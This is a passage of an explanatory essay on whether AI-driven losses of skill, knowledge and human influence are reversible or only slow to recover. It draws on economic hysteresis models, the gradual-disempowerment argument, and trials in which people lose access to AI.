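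Real economies may be close to the threshold between slow recovery and alternative stable states. In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, Allen and Donaldson (2020) fitted a model with trade and people who care about their descendants' prospects to American data from 1800 to 2000. They then simulated alternative histories in which pairs of similar-sized places, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati, might swap productivity in 1900 only. In the median place, a population 10 per cent smaller in 1900 because of the swap was still about 4 per cent smaller in 2000. If the gap closed at a constant rate, its half-life was about 70 years.

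Whether the remaining effect ever disappears depends on the exact value of the historical effect. The swaps changed the final outcome permanently across much of the statistical range of the estimates, but not all of it. So two centuries of data on a whole country, together with a detailed model, were not enough to decide between persistence and path dependence. The distinction matters because many of the alternative histories led to long-run living standards that differed by a factor of almost two.

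### Unemployment and the half-life problem

Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, asked why unemployment in Western Europe stayed high after the shocks of the 1970s and early 1980s. Part of their answer was that people with jobs have more influence over wages than people without. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession also lose this influence. The remaining "insiders" may then bargain for wages that protect their own jobs but leave employers no reason to rehire the others, so unemployment has no tendency to return to its earlier level.

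This hysteresis differs from that of the lake, which has two stable states. In the strict version of the insider model, employment can settle at any level and stays wherever the last shock left it. A boom as large as the recession would bring employment back, with no need to overshoot. Blanchard and Summers also used "hysteresis" more loosely, for cases where unemployment depends very heavily but not completely on its past. In those cases, the effects of a shock fade slowly.

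A very slow recovery is very hard to distinguish from a permanent effect. Suppose a share *ρ* of an unemployment gap carries over each year, and *ρ* is 0.95. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years, and about 21 per cent of the gap is left after 30 years. If new shocks arrive every year, the standard error of *ρ* estimated from a 30-year series is roughly 0.06, so 0.95 is less than one standard error from 1. Estimates from short series also tend to be too low. To reject a permanent effect at the usual level of confidence, the estimate from those 30 years would have to be below about 0.6. If the true value were 0.95, a researcher would need roughly 250 years of annual data to have an even chance of rejecting a permanent effect.

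Measuring unemployment more often would hardly help, as with other noisy records. Over 250 years, the level to which unemployment returns would also shift as unions, benefits and the workforce changed. Each shift would push the estimate towards 1 and make ordinary slow adjustment look permanent. A test that fails to reject a permanent effect is therefore very weak evidence that the effect is permanent.

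### Regions exposed to Chinese imports

Comparing many regions after a known shock avoids part of this problem, as it did for the Japanese cities. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared American local labour markets by how much their industries competed with imports from China. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, but in 2019 the more exposed regions still had fewer manufacturing jobs and a smaller share of adults in work.

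Nine years may be too short to distinguish a lasting change from a slow recovery. If 5 per cent of a gap closed each year, 63 per cent of it would still be there after nine. Imports also stayed far above their earlier level after they stopped surging, so even a region with a single equilibrium would not be expected to return to its old one. In this respect, the regions resemble a lake whose phosphorus input has stopped rising but has not fallen.

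*Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers through employment records from 2000 to 2019. Total employment in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but manufacturing employment kept shrinking and the share of people in work stayed low. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education and retail, and often paid relatively little. They went largely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Few former manufacturing workers moved into them, and the people working in these places when the shock hit did not fully recover their lost earnings.

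The same regions therefore count as recovered or not depending on whether one measures jobs, factories or how particular people fared. Similarly, plant mass in the Cedar Creek plots recovered in a few years, but the number of species did not. The difference matters more in a labour market, because a worker's career may end before the region recovers, leaving that worker no better off than if it had never recovered.

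### Migration, rebuilding and expectations

Migration can refill a damaged place much faster than births could, which is one reason not to expect bombed cities to behave like slow-breeding fish. But migration isn't automatic. Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that fewer people moved into or out of the exposed places, although many economic models assume that people leave a region when jobs disappear. Unlike seeds, which land on a bare plot whatever its prospects, people tend to stay away from a town they expect to fail.

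Rebuilding also starts from what survived. Japan lost about 25 per cent of its buildings and 34 per cent of its industrial machinery between 1935 and 1945, but only 7 per cent of its railways and tramways and 3.5 per cent of its bridges. Trains were running through Hiroshima again within hours. Survivors also kept their skills and knew which firms had traded with which. These remnants helped the cities recover, much as buried propagules helped the stoneworts of Lake Veluwe. The Japanese recovery is therefore poor evidence about shocks that leave buildings intact but destroy skills or institutions.

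Governments usually intervene, which makes it harder to know what would have happened without their help. In 1946 Japan designated 115 war-damaged cities for official reconstruction (Hasegawa 2015). Davis and Weinstein found that reconstruction spending had little effect. In the four cities with the heaviest destruction, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when their populations grew by 55 to 96 per cent. But the projects may have had effects that spending doesn't measure, because they also rearranged plots of land, and an official plan can persuade people that a city has a future.

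People's beliefs about recovery can affect whether it happens, which has no counterpart in a lake. If people think a city centre will recover, they may move back and make it recover, as in the model of Hiroshima. If they think a change cannot be undone, they may stop investing in the old way of doing things, and its disappearance will then seem to confirm their belief. Someone who saw only the outcome could not tell whether recovery had been impossible or too few people had expected it.

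## Arguments and models that say AI-driven change cannot be undone

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Other researchers make similar claims about a population's beliefs, shared knowledge and skills. Several of them use equations much like the lake equation. In some of these models, reversing the driver far enough restores the old state, while in others reversing the driver alone is never enough. Two models that researchers present as lock-in actually recover once the driver falls.

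### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need people to run. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but a state also needs them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits, police its citizens with automated forces and ignore them with few consequences. They compare this with states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, because companies and governments adopt AI to keep up with their competitors.

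In this argument, the driver is AI's ability to replace human work, and the state that shifts is human influence. Much of the argument requires only one stable state. If influence depends on how much institutions need people, it will fall as AI improves and stay low for as long as AI outcompetes people. That could be forever, but the cause would be AI's continuing advantage rather than a second stable state. The comparison with oil states has the same limit. It suggests that governments respond less to citizens while the oil money lasts, but it does not suggest that they stay unresponsive afterwards.

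A second stable state would need feedback, and Kulveit and colleagues describe several kinds. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to shape policy in favour of more AI. Firms and workers who expect automation invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive. Remedies can also backfire, as when state support for people who have lost their wages makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the feedback is strong enough, human influence could stay low even if AI fell back to a level at which people once had influence. But Kulveit and colleagues offer no dynamical model, and they list tipping points among the open research questions.

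*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Most of *Gradual Disempowerment* is about the loss of influence. Its argument that this loss would be permanent depends mainly on the claim that AI would weaken protest, elections and the other ways people have corrected course before.

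### Beliefs that circulate between people and models

Language models learn from what people write, and people learn from the models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop can entrench false beliefs in a population. In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes that person's earlier opinion. As a result, everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly.

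The driver is trust. If the AI gives each person's opinion a weight *λ*₁ and each person gives the AI's answer a weight *λ*₂, the outcome depends on whether

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Below this threshold, the group converges on the truth. Above it, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the group never corrects its early errors. In a group of 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. The group can then settle on any value, depending on chance errors at the start, much as employment can settle at any level in the strict insider model of unemployment.

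The proofs of lock-in assume that trust stays above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues do not analyse what happens if trust later falls, but their equations imply that the old confidence then decays while evidence keeps accumulating, so the group returns to the truth. Suppose the product in the formula is 1.1 for 100 steps, which multiplies the old confidence about 117-fold. If the product then drops to 0.9, this growth takes about 90 steps to disappear. Lock-in is therefore permanent only if something keeps trust high. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people will come to trust AI more, which might create a true second stable state, but in their equations trust does not respond to beliefs.

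They also used a language model to simulate 100 people consulting an authority that knew everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. One prompt told the simulated people to choose among beliefs the group already held, which made it harder for a lost opinion to return.

The evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 chats with versions of GPT. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at each of the three model updates that could be tested. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in chats with GPT-4 and rose in chats with GPT-3.5. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Even a clear fall would not show that the change is permanent, because each update gave users a newer model, so the data cannot show whether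 variety would recover if AI were taken away.

### Knowledge that stops renewing itself

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, which benefits others. AI that gives accurate advice on individual cases reduces the reward for studying them. General knowledge then declines, which reduces that reward further, because in the model knowledge of a case is useless without general knowledge.

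The driver is the accuracy of the AI's advice, and the state is the stock of general knowledge, *X*:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X_t + cE_t}$$

*E* is the total effort people make, *c* is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and *Σ*² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

The outcome depends on whether the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort rises when its reward rises by 1 per cent, is above or below 4. If a small stock shrinks to a hundredth of its size, maintaining it takes only a ten-thousandth as much effort. With an elasticity of 3, people still make about a thousandth of their earlier effort, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they make only a hundred-thousandth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

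Below 4, there is one stable state at every level of AI accuracy, so knowledge lost as AI improves would return if AI became less accurate. Above 4, there are two stable states until AI accuracy reaches a threshold, where the high-knowledge state disappears at a fold. This hysteresis is more severe than the lake's, because the state without general knowledge is stable at every level of accuracy, including no AI at all. Switching AI off restores knowledge only if enough knowledge remains. A summary by the MIT Stone Center therefore recommends a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. In the model, a moratorium that came too late would fail unless people also found better ways to share knowledge.

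The collapse would be slow. Even if all effort stopped, each halving of the stock would take twice as long as the one before. If the first took 10 years, the third would take 40. On a graph, the decline would seem to level off well above zero.

Collapse also requires people to cut their effort sharply. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties could prevent this, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention minimum years of medical training. In their equation, compulsory effort that adds 1 per cent of the maximum possible stock of knowledge each period sustains nearly 10 per cent of that maximum. The low state would then contain some knowledge, but it might still be a second stable state.

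In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its stability results. Older people who keep teaching would probably slow the collapse, but whether they would prevent it depends on whether anyone replaces them.

### Skills that people stop practising

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, *z*, which people build by exploring and lose when they only follow routines:

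$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta s z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z$$

Here *s* is the amount of exploration, and *η* and *ρ* set the speeds of learning and forgetting. AI that supplies finished answers lowers *s*. Battu assumes that *γ* is above 1, so groups that have lost most of their ability rebuild it slowly because they lack mentors and good routines. With his example values, *z* is stable at 0.95 without AI, and this high state disappears at a fold when AI use passes 58 per cent of its maximum. The state *z* = 0 is stable at any level of AI use. Battu calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment".

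In this example, however, people can lose most of their ability and still recover. If they stop using AI, *z* returns to its high level unless it has fallen below about 0.046. At maximum AI use, falling that far takes five times as long as an entirely unused ability takes to fall by 63 per cent. Battu did not estimate these values from data, and if *γ* is below 1, there is no threshold and recovery is smooth.

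Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar equation for human capability *H* and the share of work that people delegate to AI, *D*:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

*α* and *β* are the rates of learning and forgetting, and *ε* = 0.01 allows people to relearn from zero capability. When people choose how much to delegate, the model has two stable states: full capability with no delegation, and no capability with complete delegation. Park and colleagues say that once capability is almost gone, it would recover extremely slowly even if AI were removed, in a time of about 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α*.

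Their equation gives a much faster recovery. Removing AI sets *D* to zero, and capability then rises from nothing to half its maximum in about 4.6/*α*, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Without *ε*, a remnant of 1 per cent would regrow to half in the same time. Only a complete loss would then be permanent, and any remnant would recover after a crawl-by past a saddle. Recovery could still take a long time if people learn slowly.

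The model in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the lake. Its driver is the benefit AI offers, and people copy whichever way of working seems more rewarding. People who use AI lose skills, which makes unaided work less rewarding. But AI-assisted work also loses value as more of it appears, because it is less original. The model has two stable states only if the effect of skill loss outweighs this crowding effect.

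In the simplest version of the model, unaided work has a benefit of 1 for a fully skilled person. Most people adopt AI once its benefit rises above about 0.93, and they give it up only when the benefit falls below about 0.33. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill separately, the range of AI benefits with two stable states narrowed to about 0.79 to 0.96, because people who kept working unaided stayed skilled and others still had reason to copy them. This range disappeared when skills adapted about 2.8 times as fast as people changed their way of working. People can return to unaided work in the model because they occasionally switch at random, which keeps both ways of working in use.

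*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also finds a boundary between starting points that lead to lasting skill and those that lead to lasting reliance on AI. More capable AI moves the boundary so that more starting points end in low skill.

### Reasons a reversal might never come

People who gain from a shift can block its reversal, whereas nothing in a lake can try to stop a phosphorus cut. A government with automated surveillance could stop protests before they began, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it would not need soldiers who might refuse orders. Competition would deter even those who wanted to go back, since a company or country that gave up AI could fall behind the others. People who benefit from the new state would then control the driver, and they might not want to reverse it even if human influence would recover afterwards.

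Cost could also make AI-driven change irreversible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would need so much investment that it would compete with highly capable AI systems for resources. Institutions would then have no rational reason to pay for it. Where this threshold lies is an open question.

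Once knowledge is lost, there may also be nothing left to restore it from. Park and colleagues compare dependence on AI to the bacterium *Buchnera*, whose genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580 as its host took over functions the bacterium no longer needed to perform. Human expertise is vulnerable in a similar way because much of it is hard to write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models such knowledge as something novices acquire only by working alongside experts. If the last experts retired without training anyone, a ban on AI would not bring their knowledge back, and somebody would have to rediscover it. This is the strongest kind of irreversibility, like the extinction of a species that a lake needs for its recovery.

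### Reasons the return might only be slow

On the other hand, every generation already has to learn its skills from the one before, so societies have the means to rebuild them. Suppose a profession of 10,000 people shrinks to 100 experts, and each practitioner can train one novice every five years. Ignoring retirements, the profession would have 400 members after ten years and need about 33 years to regain its old size. Someone who checked after ten years would probably think the loss was permanent, although nothing was keeping the profession small.

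Institutions may take longer to rebuild, because they need experienced staff and public confidence as well as trained people. Individual skills seem to change much faster. Frigerio and colleagues cite evidence that unused cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months, and their model assumes that people relearn at the same rate. If so, a loss that lasted decades after people resumed practice would have to come from something that recovers more slowly than individual memory, such as the supply of teachers.

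A lasting loss can also occur without a second stable state. In Ide's model, automating entry-level work can slow economic growth by moving novices away from the best experts. If novices later returned to those experts, growth would presumably recover, but output could remain below the path it would otherwise have followed because of the years of slower growth.

### A driver that nobody has turned back

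These explanations are hard to tell apart mainly because the driver is still increasing. AI is becoming more capable and people are using it more, so both explanations predict that skills, knowledge or influence will stay depressed or keep falling. For the same reason, ecologists would not test a lake for hysteresis while its phosphorus input was still rising. The lack of recovery so far therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

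Park and colleagues fitted four models to seven average scores from an international mathematics test between 2003 and 2022. Their own model, driven by mobile internet use, explained 92 per cent of the variation, compared with 82 to 88 per cent for three simpler curves. The models' predictions differ most about what would happen if people lost the technology. But internet use rose from under 5 to 90 per cent over the period and never fell, so the scores cannot test those predictions.

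*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. A pause in progress would not settle whether the change can be undone, because the driver would stop rising but remain high, as Chinese imports did after 2010.

The choice of driver also matters. Battu treats AI use as the driver, so a ban would reverse the driver. Frigerio and colleagues treat AI use as part of the state and the benefit AI offers as the driver. A ban would then change the state but not the driver, and people might return to AI as soon as the ban ended. A few people have temporarily lost access to AI, which provides some evidence about individual skills but very little about institutions.

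The following illustration uses invented numbers to compare two models of a profession's skill, *S*, where 1 is the level before AI. Both depend on the amount of unaided practice, *u*, which is also 1 before AI, and time is in years:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=0.06\,(u-S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dS}{dt}=0.06\left(u\,\frac{1.017\,S^8}{S^8+0.6^8}-S\right)$$

In the first model, practice always builds skill, and full practice leads to a single equilibrium at 1. In the second, practice builds little skill when average skill is low, because too few people can teach. With full practice, this model has stable states at 0 and 1, separated by a threshold at about 0.64.

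Suppose AI cuts practice to a tenth of its old level for ten years, and then practice returns to normal. As percentages of its old level, skill changes as follows:

| Year | Practice | One equilibrium | Two stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls to a tenth | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | A tenth | 77 | 77 |
| 10 | Returns to normal | 59 | 59 |
| 15 | Normal | 70 | 53 |
| 20 | Normal | 78 | 43 |
| 30 | Normal | 88 | 24 |

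The two models differ by at most one percentage point during the first ten years. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average score on a yearly test of 100 people would have a standard error of 1.5 points, which is too large to distinguish the models. In the second model, skill falls below the threshold after a little over eight years, but the test scores would not show when this happens.

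The records match because they mostly show forgetting, which works the same way in both models. The models differ in how people relearn, and hardly anyone relearns while practice is at a tenth of its old level. If practice stopped completely, the two records would be identical, no matter how long the researchers watched.

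## What happens when people lose access to AI

People start to relearn a skill only when they go back to working without AI, so studies in which AI is interrupted or withdrawn come closest to reversing the driver. Most of them test people once, between a few minutes and a few months after the change. If people then do worse than they did before AI, or worse than others who never had it, they have become dependent on it, but this doesn't show that the loss will last. In the previous section's two models of a profession, skill is at 59 per cent on the day normal practice resumes, whether it is about to recover or collapse. Showing that a change is irreversible requires at least one more measurement, after people have had time to practise.

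### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tracked this share at four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres were part of a trial, so they used the software on some days and not on others. Without the software, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

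AI use, the driver here, never went back to zero, because the same doctors used AI on other days. Nobody measured recovery. It is also uncertain how much of the fall AI caused. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean (unusually high figures tend to come down by chance).

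Even with AI running, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was lower than the earlier rate, though not significantly. Reliance on the software would explain this difference only if the software missed growths that the doctors used to catch, so busier clinics or a different mix of patients may be part of the explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse unaided after using AI.

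Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, removed the AI completely. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which they could do without waiting for laboratory results:

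| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In neither group did the rate after removal differ significantly from the rate before AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.)

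That may be right, but the Norwegian trial found no loss, so it could not show recovery from one. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and perhaps never relied on it much. Their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations after AI was removed came on average 17 months later than those before it was introduced, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal. The researchers also pooled all the examinations in each phase, which would mostly average out a drop that lasted a few weeks.

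Another colonoscopy study has the same problem. Okumura's team found that unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced, and a commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway.

Recovery is harder to detect than the original loss because it is usually smaller at first. If AI really had lowered detection from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, researchers would need about 3,200 examinations in each of two periods for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a recovery of half that loss. The Polish comparison had 1,443 examinations in total.

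### Practice that never happened

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested AI in mathematics lessons. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4. When they lost access, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it, according to the summary *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. A tutor version with safeguards largely avoided this.

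The comparison group practised without AI during the same sessions, so the 17 per cent difference could be learning that did not take place rather than knowledge that students lost. Students who missed the practice can still do it later, but the trial did not test whether anyone caught up.

The gap can appear quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some online participants GPT-5 in a sidebar for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. These participants solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout.

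Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The final analysis left out 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with AI. In a second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before anyone had access to the AI. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), or a fifth of a standard deviation, and was still statistically significant.

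Some of the remaining gap may reflect effort more than skill. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and those who had lost AI skipped more, although the difference could have been chance in the second experiment. Skipping would account for about half the gap in both experiments if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.

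All of this took about 15 minutes. Someone annoyed at losing a helper halfway through might be back to normal that afternoon, but someone who had never understood fractions would still struggle with them. Performance on three problems cannot distinguish between these cases.

Not every trial finds an immediate loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants answered questions without AI just after finishing a task. Those who had used AI for the task did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated AI users did slightly better. But the questions were about that same task, and the paper avoids calling the benefit learning because nobody had to solve a new problem.

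### Essays and ideas

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded the electrical activity of people's brains while they wrote essays over four months. Each of the 54 participants used a language model, a search engine or no tools for three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the language model wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The former AI users showed weaker connectivity (coordination between signals from different parts of the brain) in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower engagement.

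The study lasted four months, but exposure to AI was limited to three writing sessions, with one more session after the switch. In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also note that participants repeated earlier essay prompts in the fourth session, so familiarity with the topic could have changed their brain activity, and no group repeated a prompt with the same tool as before. They also found contradictory statements in the study about which of the two switched groups quoted their essays more accurately. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that the results should not be overinterpreted. The study cannot show whether habitual AI use changes how people think in the long run.

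Another experiment did test people twice after they lost access. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, asked 61 students to think of unusual uses for everyday objects and to invent product features. Half of them used ChatGPT for five days, and their ideas scored higher for novelty and usefulness. On the seventh day everyone worked without ChatGPT, and the researchers report that the advantage had disappeared. They report the same result from a test about a month later, which had a single task, thinking of new uses for a sponge.

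The former users returned to the control group's level but did not fall below it, so five days of ChatGPT did no visible damage to their creativity. In the paper's detailed results, they had a small but significant advantage in novelty after a month, although the text reports no difference.

A month after the experiment, the ChatGPT group's answers were still more alike than the control group's. The researchers used a language model to score how close in meaning the students' answers were, with 1 meaning identical. Before the experiment, the average was 0.36 in the control group and 0.35 in the ChatGPT group. A month afterwards, it was 0.33 and 0.39. If the difference is real, five days of using ChatGPT had an effect that lasted for weeks after the experiment. But the scores varied a good deal from one task to another, and the final difference comes from one task and 61 people. Students may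 also have kept using ChatGPT for their own work during that month, in which case the influence had not been removed.

### Two weeks without a chatbot

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of people adjusting to the loss of AI. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and information. They paid about half of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent on other devices. Participants answered five surveys from the start to the end of the experiment and shorter daily questions in between.

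Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. People in the two-week group also reported interacting with more people each day, and some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The gap between the groups grew over the two weeks, so people were probably still adjusting when the experiment ended, and nobody knows where they would have settled. Loneliness fell most among people with the oldest ChatGPT accounts, which is the opposite of what one would expect if long use made its social effects harder to undo.

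Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, people who had given it up for two weeks were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. On a graph, this would look like the start of a loop, with AI use back at its old level and loneliness lagging behind. However, AI use may not have fully returned to its old level, because these people reported using AI less than the control group did. Among those who shared their usage records, that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

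There are other reasons for caution. Only 442 people answered the later survey. By the end of the main experiment, 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group had dropped out, and about a fifth of those who finished the longer abstention had broken it. Everyone knew which group they were in. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most. Zhao and colleagues had no measurements from before participants first used ChatGPT, so they could not tell whether loneliness had returned to its original level or only moved towards it.

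### Bans and outages

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block in late April. Unlike participants in a trial, Italian users had not volunteered, and the block affected a whole country at once.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. The chance that an Italian developer with an employer or other affiliation released software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then returned to normal. Output may have recovered because developers regained access to ChatGPT rather than because they had learned to manage without it. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and use of the anonymity network Tor both rose sharply in Italy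 at the same time.

The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced this analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied more than 36,000 developers over four working days before the block and four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output. Developers became less likely to close reported problems in their code, by about a third of the average rate. Less experienced developers became roughly 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the block, estimates that productivity fell by 8.7 per cent in the first week. The estimate stops there because workarounds would weaken any later comparison.

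The studies disagree about the immediate effect of Italy's block, which is also a poor test of recovery. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few developers could have lost much skill by using it. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available. Developers now use far more capable systems for much more of their work, so a similar block today would probably disrupt them more.

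Service outages cut people off without warning and can show how much they rely on a service. But outages usually last hours, which leaves people hardly any time to relearn anything.

School bans could last much longer. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the moratorium in Los Angeles applies to all students. It is too early to know how either will affect learning. Students can still use AI at home, so the driver may stay partly on here too.

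### Skills, habits and institutions

The table compares how long people used AI with how long researchers observed them without it.

| Study | Time with AI | Time without AI | Did researchers measure recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | About 3 months | Some days only | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | About 100 or more examinations for most doctors | 14 to 260 examinations per doctor | Found no loss |
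| Bastani and colleagues | Four school sessions | A test | No |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | 10 to 15 minutes | Three problems | No |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Three sessions | One session | No |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Five days | Tests after a day and about a month | Partly |
| Zhao and colleagues | At least a month | Two weeks | Yes, but with no level from before AI |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Up to four months | Four working days, with workarounds | No |

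For adults who already have a skill, these results don't require a second stable state. They could be explained by a fast return to a single equilibrium, or by no loss of skill at all. The results don't rule out a lasting loss in people who have relied on AI for years, because few participants had used it that long.

Students who are still learning, by contrast, may have no earlier level to return to. The gap could close if a school teaches the missed material again, or widen if later lessons depend on it. Liu, Christian and colleagues chose fractions partly because trouble with them predicts later difficulties in mathematics. A student might therefore stay behind for years simply because nobody retaught the missed lessons, even if no feedback keeps the student there.

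Social habits began to change within two weeks of giving up AI, which counts against the idea that they are fixed once formed. Of the effects here, only the similarity of students' ideas seems to have lasted about a month after access ended. The similarity could have persisted because recovery is slow, because students kept using AI privately, or by chance. Two tests are too few to estimate how long recovery would take.

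None of the studies measured what happens to staffing, training or institutions. They also took place in settings that still had most of what people need to recover. The Polish endoscopists had been doctors for an average of almost 28 years and had learned to find adenomas long before the software arrived. Hospitals still had senior staff, the Turkish school still had its teachers, and people who gave up ChatGPT could ask a colleague. A profession that had stopped training novices might have no such people left, so even a quick recovery in a trial would be weak evidence that the profession could recover.

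A trial in which paid volunteers give up AI for two weeks doesn't put their employers at a disadvantage, so it leaves out the competitive pressure that could prevent a reversal. A closer test would be to follow a firm that had cut its junior jobs because of AI and then stopped using it. The study would have to last as long as it takes to train new experts, which in medicine can be more than ten years.

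## Tests that separate a slow return from a second stable state

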